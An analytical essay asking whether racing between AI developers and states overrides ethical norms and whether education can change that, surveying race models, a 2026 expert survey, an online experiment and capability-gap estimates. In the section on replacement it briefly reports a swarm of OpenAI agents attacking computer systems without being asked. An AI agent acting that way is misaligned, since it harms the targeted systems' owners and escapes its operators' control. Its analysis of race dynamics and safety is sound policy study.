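# Does competition drive AI development whatever ethical norms say, and can education change that?

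## The claim and its parts

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) hold that companies and states will build its most powerful forms regardless of ethical norms. They argue that the economic and military rewards are so large that a less scrupulous rival will overtake anyone who holds back. A common reply is that education could change this, because the people who will one day run laboratories, companies and ministries may decide differently if they learn ethics or learn what can go wrong. Both positions are older than today's AI industry.

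Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, argued that competition would drive technology towards a "Singularity", the point at which it produces minds more intelligent than human ones and those minds take over the work of invention. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993, he wrote that the economic, military and even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so compelling that "passing laws, or having customs" against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first" (Vinge, 1993). He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat.

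Vinge asserted this more than he argued for it. His only example of a law against thinking machines comes from a novel. His sentence about "someone else" is convincing when one country imposes a ban, because other countries remain free. But he extended the claim to a world in which all governments are afraid, and he did not explain who the "someone else" would be if they acted on that fear together.

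A few paragraphs later he softened the claim. He wrote that people are still the ones who start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", so events may turn out less harmful than they otherwise would. He compared this to an avalanche, which a small nudge can set off, and admitted that nobody may know which nudge is right.

David Brin, another science-fiction writer, answered Vinge in 1998 and brought education into the argument. He too thought the Singularity likely. He thought humanity would need to grow rapidly in sanity and wisdom to survive the spread of the means of mass destruction to more and more nations, groups and individuals. He took hope from the education of Western citizens, which he judged higher than ever and perhaps still rising fast, though he gave no figures. He hoped educated people would be wise enough to live with the technology, but did not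 suggest they would stop it.

### Three meanings of "regardless"

Someone who says that AI development proceeds regardless of norms may mean that the technology will arrive eventually, that norms don't change when it arrives, or that they don't change how carefully its makers build it. These claims are separate but easy to confuse.

A teenager whose friends are all learning to drive will almost certainly drive one day, even if her parents dislike cars. But they can refuse to pay for lessons until she is nineteen, and insist that she practise through a winter of rain and darkness before she takes friends on the motorway. Their disapproval doesn't stop her from driving, but it delays her by two years and makes her a much safer driver, which addresses most of what parents worry about.

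The claim about eventual arrival is the easiest to defend, partly because it sets no date, so even a forty-year delay would be compatible with it. Vinge did give dates (he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030), but he based them on the trend in computer hardware. He considered that the Singularity might not happen because hardware levelled off or machine intelligence proved impossible, but not because people decided against it.

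Vinge had a separate argument about care. He thought that rules of conduct strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than versions without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This is in some tension with his remark about initial conditions, since the amount of safety the builders put in is presumably one of them.

For anyone deciding what to do about AI, when and how carefully it is built matters more than whether it is eventually built. Delay gives safety researchers and legislators time to work, and care directly affects how much harm the technology does. A norm could therefore be worth having if it slowed development or made it more careful, even if it never stopped a project.

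### The argument in four premises

The driving force in the argument is competitive pressure, the loss an actor expects if it goes slower or more carefully than its rivals. Between firms the pressure is economic: customers, investors and staff may leave. Between states it is strategic. To get from competitive pressure to the conclusion that norms are powerless, one needs four premises:

1. Being ahead brings a large reward.
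2. Keeping the norm costs speed.
3. What one actor declines to do, another soon does.
4. No norm has enough force to change this.

Each premise is a matter of degree. The reward in premise 1 has to be large and go mainly to whoever comes first, because a company that earns nearly as much in second place has little reason to hurry. Premise 2 is plainly true of some norms. For example, a two-month safety test delays a release by two months unless the company can run it alongside other work. The premise is less plainly true of a test that finds a fault before customers do, since that may save time overall.

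Premise 3 concerns replaceability, the degree to which others will do what one actor declines to do. The premise depends on how long "soon" is. Suppose a company gives up a project it would have finished in January, and a rival finishes the same project in March. The refusal has delayed the project by two months. If the rival instead finishes in March three years later, the delay is more than three years, and it would be odd to call the refusal futile.

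Premise 4 can fail in two ways. A norm may change the rewards. For instance, if engineers prefer to work for a careful employer, the careful firm recruits more easily and loses less than expected. Or the norm may leave the rewards as they were but make people willing to accept the loss. This second way requires discretion, meaning that a decision-maker can choose differently without her board removing her or her rivals driving the company out of business.

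The three meanings of "regardless" depend on these premises to different degrees. The claim that the technology will eventually arrive requires a reward and one willing builder at some point. The claim about schedule requires the strict form of premise 3, in which replacements come quickly. The claim about care depends mostly on premise 2, and it does not require anyone to be reckless by temperament, since developers who want safety may still cut it in a formal model of such a race. Evidence that refutes one version of the claim therefore may not refute another.

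### Norms, commitments and rules

Laws and customs work differently, but Vinge put them in one phrase, as if competition affected both in the same way. An ethical norm is a shared standard of conduct that people uphold through conscience, reputation or professional codes, without legal penalties. For example, engineers who expect one another to report a known fault share a norm, whether or not a law requires it.

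A voluntary commitment is a company's published promise about its own conduct. For example, a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, might promise to hold back any model that fails a particular safety test. Outsiders can compare the promise with what the company does, which is harder with an unwritten norm, but the company can change the promise on its own.

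A binding rule is a law or treaty obligation with a penalty for breaking it. When a norm calls for two rivals to spend two months on testing, a rival that skips the testing gains two months and loses at most some reputation. If a law requires the testing and the fine is heavy enough, skipping it brings no gain, so the law changes the competitive incentives, at least for everyone it covers.

Premise 4 is only about norms, and it could be true of them but false of binding rules. Vinge's full conclusion also requires that states cannot or will not make rules that bind all the serious competitors. However, legislators rarely ban something that nobody thinks is wrong, so a norm too weak to restrain a company may still help produce a law that does.

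### What education would have to do

The hope that teaching can alter the course of AI also breaks into parts, which form a chain:

1. Teaching changes what people believe or value.
2. Changed beliefs or values change what they decide.
3. Changed decisions change outcomes despite competition.

The effect of education shrinks at each step between the classroom and the development of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a course changes the outlook of half its students, that half of those later make an important decision differently, and that half of those decisions survive pressure from rivals. Then one student in eight has made a difference. How much that matters depends on who the students are. Changing what one in eight chief executives does would be remarkable, but the same share of junior programmers might have no noticeable effect.

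Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. A student may score higher on a test of moral reasoning and later ship a faulty product. A manager may refuse to ship it and lose the customer to a competitor. The four premises are a problem for the education argument at the last link, because if they all hold, even perfect teaching changes only who builds AI. Teaching can get around these premises by reaching either people who have discretion or people who can change the competition by writing binding rules.

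"Education" also covers several activities with different aims. Providing information about risk, such as briefing legislators on how an AI model might help someone build a weapon, aims to change beliefs and relies on listeners already caring about the outcome. Ethics teaching, such as a university course in which computing students argue over cases, aims to shape values and moral reasoning. Professional training prepares people for particular decisions in their jobs, such as how a judge should weigh a certain kind of evidence, and may leave their values unchanged.

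Recruitment into safety work, such as a fellowship that places a young researcher in an AI safety team, changes who holds the post even if it changes no one's mind. Its success is hard to measure because applicants probably cared about safety already. If they later behave differently from their colleagues, the difference may be due to who chose the training rather than to the training itself, which is known as a selection effect.

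### How widely experts share the worry

The broadest recent evidence on what experts think of competitive pressure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and sees the others' answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for three rounds held between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round.

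The study covered 24 risks. The experts on its panel spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they said they knew, covering the years 2025 to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy or privacy. The experts did this once for a world where organisations and governments add no new AI safeguards, and once for a world where they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

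"Competitive dynamics", the panel's term for racing between developers or states, shared the highest average severity with two other risks. These are the four risks with the highest severity scores:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
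| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The last column counts against fatalism. The experts thought that modest measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, a steeper proportional fall than for the other three. They would not have answered this way if they believed that premise 4 was true and also applied to laws. However, their estimates don't show which measures would reduce the risk, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the safeguards short. One expert may have pictured a professional code and another an international treaty.

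The panel worked from a definition in which competitors develop and release AI so fast that they are more likely to release unsafe systems. This definition concerns how careful developers are, so the experts were not judging whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does.

The numbers have limits. Only 68 of the 272 claimed knowledge of competitive dynamics, and specialists may be especially pessimistic about their own subject. Some panel members had nominated themselves, which probably attracted people who were more worried. Just nine reported working for a frontier AI company. Although the specialists considered competitive dynamics a grave risk, it was not among the five most popular choices when the whole panel picked its top three concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent.

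The written comments show the disagreement better than the averages. One expert predicted that market forces will push firms to release models even when they know internally that great harm is probable, as has happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought the race would be fairly easy to slow. This expert argued that developers all want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, so they could set up a jointly owned insurance company and police one another through it, with a small push from government. The same expert was less certain about relations between states. Saeri and colleagues agree with premise 2. They judge voluntary action by developers insufficient because a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone while everyone shares the benefit.

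Dario Amodei, who heads the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote about competitive pressure from a company's side in his 2026 essays, but President Donald Trump has stated the claim most bluntly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His administration has promised to dismantle regulatory barriers that it considers unnecessary to winning. This position combines premises 1 and 2 and applies them to binding rules. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote the slogan in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* to attack the policy. They also point to a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

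They first dispute the reward for racing. At most one side can win such a race, and it may not be the United States. The race could also cause a war, and the winner might build something that no human controls, which would make winning worthless. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and with others.

One could accept all of this and still expect a race, because showing that racing is foolish does not show that states will avoid it. Rendall and colleagues also write that China, the supposed opponent, does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. This bears more directly on the claim. If they are right, premise 3 is at present weaker between the two states than the slogan implies, and the United States would lose less by going more carefully than critics of that choice fear. A new policy in Beijing could change that.

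## Why developers who want safety may still cut it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that all fear an AI disaster and know how to make one less likely. The teams in the model still skimp on precautions, because each would rather win a little less safely than lose.

The model assumes the first two premises, that winning brings a reward and that precautions slow development, so it can't confirm either. It can show how strongly each must hold before careful developers stop taking precautions.

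### A race between careful teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The safety level is the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster if it comes first. A team at 1 takes every precaution, while a team at 0 takes none and is certain to cause a disaster if it wins.

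A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7. It scores 0.2 and loses to a less able team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.3. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, so here it is 60 per cent.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. No team likes risk, so a team without rivals would choose a safety level of 1.

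Now take two teams that know each other's capability. The more able team is the leader, and the difference in capability is its lead. The trailing team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. Its expected payoff is then the leader's safety level × (1 − enmity).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just below the leader's safety level minus the lead. Its expected payoff is then that lower safety level, because it gets 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 otherwise.

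Overtaking pays when

leader's safety level − lead > leader's safety level × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to

leader's safety level > lead ÷ enmity.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of lead ÷ enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues report the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The trailing team has no reason to cut safety further, because its expected payoff is 0.2 whether it lets the leader win (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 per cent.

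We can imagine the teams getting there in small steps. Both begin with full precautions and an enmity of 0.5. The trailing team expects 0.5 if it loses, but it can win by dropping its safety level to just under 0.8, so it does. The leader then lowers its own safety level slightly and is ahead again. The trailing team responds with another small cut, and this continues until the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the trailing team's is 0.2. The leader now expects 0.4 instead of 1, and the trailing team 0.2 instead of 0.5, so both are worse off. This is a race to the bottom, in which each actor lowers its standards because the others may.

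The formula also makes the first premise more precise, because the reward that matters is the difference between winning and a rival winning. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader keeps every precaution, however large the benefits of AI. Norms and trust could therefore make development safer by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

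But when the lead is zero, the leader's safety level is zero if there is any enmity at all. That seems too pessimistic, because the model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In a real race luck would matter too, so a team would gain less from a tiny cut in safety.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. In one setting, each team knows only its own capability. In another, it doesn't know even that, which they thought was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. In both settings, the teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

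The chances of disaster below come from their formulas, with capability ranging from 0 to 1. In that range, the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
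| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row of the table. Where capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the best team and the next shrinks, from a third of the capability range with two teams to a sixth with five. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. If capability ranges from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five.

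Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, as the table shows. But more knowledge does not always increase the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a team that can see it is far ahead has less to fear.

The range of capability also bears on the second premise. When it widens, the speed lost to precautions matters less relative to skill, and danger falls in every setting. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could do much to change the range, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

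### When trust can help

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a bargain whatever the other does, even though both do better if both keep it than if neither does. An assurance game, or stag hunt, differs in that each side prefers to keep the bargain if the other does.

A philosophy teacher set out the two games in a 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. The winner gains something at the loser's expense if it keeps control of its AI, and both suffer a disaster if it doesn't. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning. Suppose a controlled victory is worth +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and a disaster costs each side 9. One side's expected payoffs are then:

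| What happens | 5% chance of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the other holds back | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does. At 20 per cent it is an assurance game, in which a side still does better by building if its rival builds, but does better by holding back if its rival holds back. With these payoffs the game changes at 10 per cent, and the threshold is lower if disaster is worse relative to victory.

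Trust has different effects in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that fully trusts its rival to hold back can still gain 0.5 by cheating. A norm can help if it changes the payoffs, for example by making cheating shameful enough to outweigh the gain, but the game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of retaliation may also restrain two sides that meet repeatedly. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, however, neither a shared expectation nor a sincere promise is enough to prevent cheating.

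In the assurance game, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 44 per cent likely to do so. At 11 per cent, just above the risk at which the assurance game begins, it needs to be about 90 per cent confident. Norms, reputations and inspections can provide that confidence, while a legal minimum standard of safety would change the payoffs.

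The post treats the chance of disaster as a fact that both sides share, but people act on what they believe. If one government puts the chance at 5 per cent and the other at 20, the first will want to build, and the second, expecting this, will want to build as well. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but 10 per cent is exactly the point at which the better choice changes in the example above. The payoffs are also uncertain. A reader of the post added that an individual decision-maker may hope AI will save him from ageing and death, which would make victory worth far more to him than the table allows.

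A similar problem arises in the 2013 model, in which teams choose how carefully to build. If both teams promise full precautions, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the trailing team gets 0.5 by keeping the promise and nearly 0.8 by breaking it, even if the leader keeps its own. With the same lead but enmity below 0.2, the trailing team does better by keeping the promise.

### What later models change

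In the 2013 model, one team wins a single prize, but AI companies earn money along the way. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, gave developers a small benefit at each step of the race as well as a large prize at the end. In their model, unsafe developers move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The simulated developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has brought larger gains.

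Han and colleagues found three zones of risk when the race is short and the final prize dominates. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, developers cut corners and are better off for it as a group. Above 78 per cent, they choose safety without outside pressure. Between these values, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would gain if all were safe.

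The upper boundary comes from comparing what safe and unsafe developers win on average. A safe developer wins half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one, which averages a quarter. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, which averages three quarters, and it wins 1.5 times as fast. Safety therefore does better only if the risk of a setback cancels at least seven ninths, or 78 per cent, of the unsafe developer's expected winnings.

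In a long race, the small benefits outweigh the distant prize. Safe developers, and those who copy their rival's last move, then do better than reckless ones if setbacks or detection are likely enough. The first premise therefore holds only if the prize is near as well as large. However, the model's standard for acceptable risk may be looser than a regulator's, because welfare is measured by the developers' average benefits. Cutting corners could raise welfare by that measure and still harm bystanders.

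Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously and can speed up or pause at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

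The firms race when that risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, with the leader waiting for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels, both patterns are stable, much as in an assurance game, and expectations can decide which one occurs. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

The firms in this model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster does to society. A norm that made executives feel some of that harm as their own could therefore matter even under strong competition, at least for firms near a boundary between the zones.

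Their result on secrecy seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, pacing becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model chooses its precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push it to cut them. Firms that can watch each other and react can use the same information to keep a bargain. This second case seems more realistic for companies that release models every few months.

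A race can be more dangerous when one side is behind than when the two are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But a hostile and fairly capable laggard will cut corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it draws level.

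In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms leads those firms to favor speed over safety. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Competition would then drive AI development even against the firms' own interests.

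Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why laboratories hurry: they compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, because a catastrophe also destroys what its rivals have at stake. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common pace, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 per cent.

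Gan, averaging the results of two methods of calculation, attributes 65 per cent of the gap in risk in the severe scenario to competition. In a milder scenario, where development at full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, competition accounts for 44 per cent. The rest of the gap would disappear if every laboratory counted its rivals' losses as its own. Such a shared conscience could therefore reduce the risk considerably in the milder scenario, but less in the severe one. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

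These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the model's laboratories would race as fast as he had assumed. The model can show what follows if competition is that strong, but it is not evidence that real competition is that strong.

The weakest part of the 2013 model is probably its assumption that every precaution lowers a team's score. Some precautions also improve the product, as when training makes a model follow its users' instructions more reliably. A company will take those even without a norm, so the second premise applies only to the rest. None of these models can be used to estimate how large that group is, because the effect of safety on a team's performance is one of their inputs.

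However, making safety easier to achieve may help less than expected. Stafford and colleagues found that when states are not already using the riskiest technologies, work that makes those technologies safer can tempt states to deploy them. The added recklessness cancels some or even all of the improvement.

Most of the models also have just two or three similar players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the United States and China as identical competitors, lists this as a limitation. Differences between players can matter a great deal, because a front-runner and a laggard have unequal reasons to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models such a pair, with payoffs much like those in the 2013 model, and argues from this that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

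Together, the models support the claim only under certain conditions. Developers who want safety can still cut it when the prize is near, when they would hate to see a rival win, and when precautions are expensive. They would not cut it under a wide range of other conditions in the same models.

### An experiment with paired players

Experiments can at least test whether people behave as the models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others timed out or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant.

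In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything earned in the race. The risk rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk. The rules explained this, and players could see their current risk on screen in each round.

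Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. Neither prediction held up. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choices between gambles did not predict their choices in the race.

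They added the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. This difference is statistically significant, though only barely in the main sample. But the groups played at different times and came from different mixes of countries. South Africans made up more than two thirds of the 10 per cent group and under a quarter of the 60 per cent group. Once the analysis controls for such differences, the level of risk no longer has a significant effect.

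The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was imitation. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, and participants who had fallen behind seemed to take more risks.

These analyses were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The effect of falling behind is especially fragile. It is barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and both estimates apply only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. After a player chose Unsafe, the estimates reverse, and players who are ahead are more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again.

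The evidence for imitation is stronger, but it weakens (p = 0.057) in the registered analysis, which allows each pair to have its own general level of risk-taking. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

The results still give reason to doubt that telling developers about danger will be enough to make them careful. The participants knew the risk to their own money, and raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no visible difference. In the 90 per cent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. Participants knew this but still did not reach mutual restraint. A warning might do more if rivals heard it together and could see each other act on it, although a developer may also be mistaken about what its rivals are doing.

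However, trust alone would not have solved the players' problem. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step with very little risk. This small temptation exists at every level of danger in the experiment, so the player's situation is more like the trailing team's in the 2013 model than like a pure assurance game.

These results are weak evidence about how AI laboratories behave. The players were strangers competing for £2 over about ten rounds. They had no colleagues who might resign in protest, no customers and no regulator, and their choices couldn't harm anyone outside the game. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices. Some players may have chosen the unsafe option because it paid more in each round, regardless of competition.

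The rule about setbacks is even further from the real fear about AI. Only the winner of the game can suffer a setback, whereas coming second would not protect a laboratory from a catastrophe. A player who cuts corners and loses keeps all its round earnings, and Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that the best plan at 90 per cent risk includes staying half a step behind a reckless rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up that gives the same game to language models, keeps the same rule about setbacks.

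## Whether someone else would build it anyway

People also often defend building AI with the third premise, that if one developer declines to do something, another will soon do it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Whether this is a good reason for a careful company to take part depends on how soon another developer would take its place and how careful that developer would be.

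### Three kinds of replacement

Suppose a tobacco company asks a chemist to develop a sweeter flavouring for cigarettes. If a colleague can do the job just as well and as quickly, the chemist is fully replaceable, and her refusal changes nothing for smokers. She may still refuse because she doesn't want to take part, but she can't claim that refusing protects anyone.

If a chemist refuses and the company needs a year to replace her, the product stays off the market for that year, and a health ministry might ban it in that time.

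If a chemist turns down a job and the only other candidate would skip toxicity tests, her refusal can do harm. She might protect more people by taking the job and insisting on the tests, though the company may overrule her. If the other candidate can't start for a year, she also has to weigh the year's delay against the missing tests.

Amodei's argument assumes that whoever built it instead would be less careful, and some evidence supports this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. It is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it, and people who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

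However, the nearest replacement for an American developer is usually another American developer. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI and Google would take over its customers long before any authoritarian state did. Those companies may be less careful, but Amodei doesn't draw a clear line between them and Anthropic. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, he wrote that every developer should act as if it had happened to them, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. His point about authoritarian powers applies mainly if all the leading American companies hold back together.

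### What an extra developer does to the others

One more developer can make a difference even if someone will certainly build advanced AI. A new entrant can make the others hurry. It competes for their customers, they learn from its results which methods work, and investors who see it succeed fund more rivals. In most versions of the 2013 race model, adding a team raised the risk of disaster.

Amodei partly accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks a careful company can make AI safer overall. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always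 become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi replies that Anthropic's participation also leads others to race to superintelligence, and that the company could set an example from second place. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, made the related objection that if people who are sincerely worried build AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but would still prefer that nobody was moving towards superintelligence.

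We can put the disagreement in numbers. Suppose that without the careful company, the winner of the race has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the careful company enters, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins. If its entry doesn't affect the others, the overall risk falls to 17 per cent. If the extra competition raises the others' risk from 20 to 25 per cent, the overall risk is 20.5 per cent, slightly higher than if the company had stayed out. The overall risk stays at 20 per cent if the company's entry raises the others' risk by about 4.3 percentage points.

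Nobody has measured that increase, or how much a careful company improves its rivals. Amodei's account of recruitment is plausible, but it justifies the existence of the company he runs, and he gives no figures.

### How far apart the developers are

The leading American companies are so close that it is hard to say which is ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 scored 155.3 and 155.9, and one that Google released two weeks later scored 156.6. Each score has a margin of error of several points. Meta reached 155.1 on 8 April, about two months after Anthropic reached a similar level.

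Smaller developers trail the leading companies. A scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates supports, said the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

The evidence on China comes from Epoch AI's index, CAISI's test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a later Epoch AI estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The UK's AI Security Institute has compared open-weight models on narrow cyber tasks with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports the results.

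| Leader and follower | What the testers compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and open-weight models | Epoch index, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Closed and open-weight models | Cyber tasks, 2026 (Clark) | 4 to 7 months |
| United States and China | Epoch index, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government tests, April 2026 (CAISI) | About 8 months |
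| Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI report, autumn 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 months |

Some reports give the gap in points instead of months, which can be misleading because a difference in points doesn't measure how long the follower needs to catch up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On a different index in late November 2026, the best Chinese model had 47 points and Anthropic's had 65, according to Tom's Hardware, though that index had recently changed its method.

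The ranking also changes quickly. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In the same article, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

Premise 3 therefore nearly holds in its strict form among the top American companies. If one of them gives up a project, another will probably have something similar within weeks or a few months. Between the United States and China, the premise holds only with a delay, which has recently been about half a year or more.

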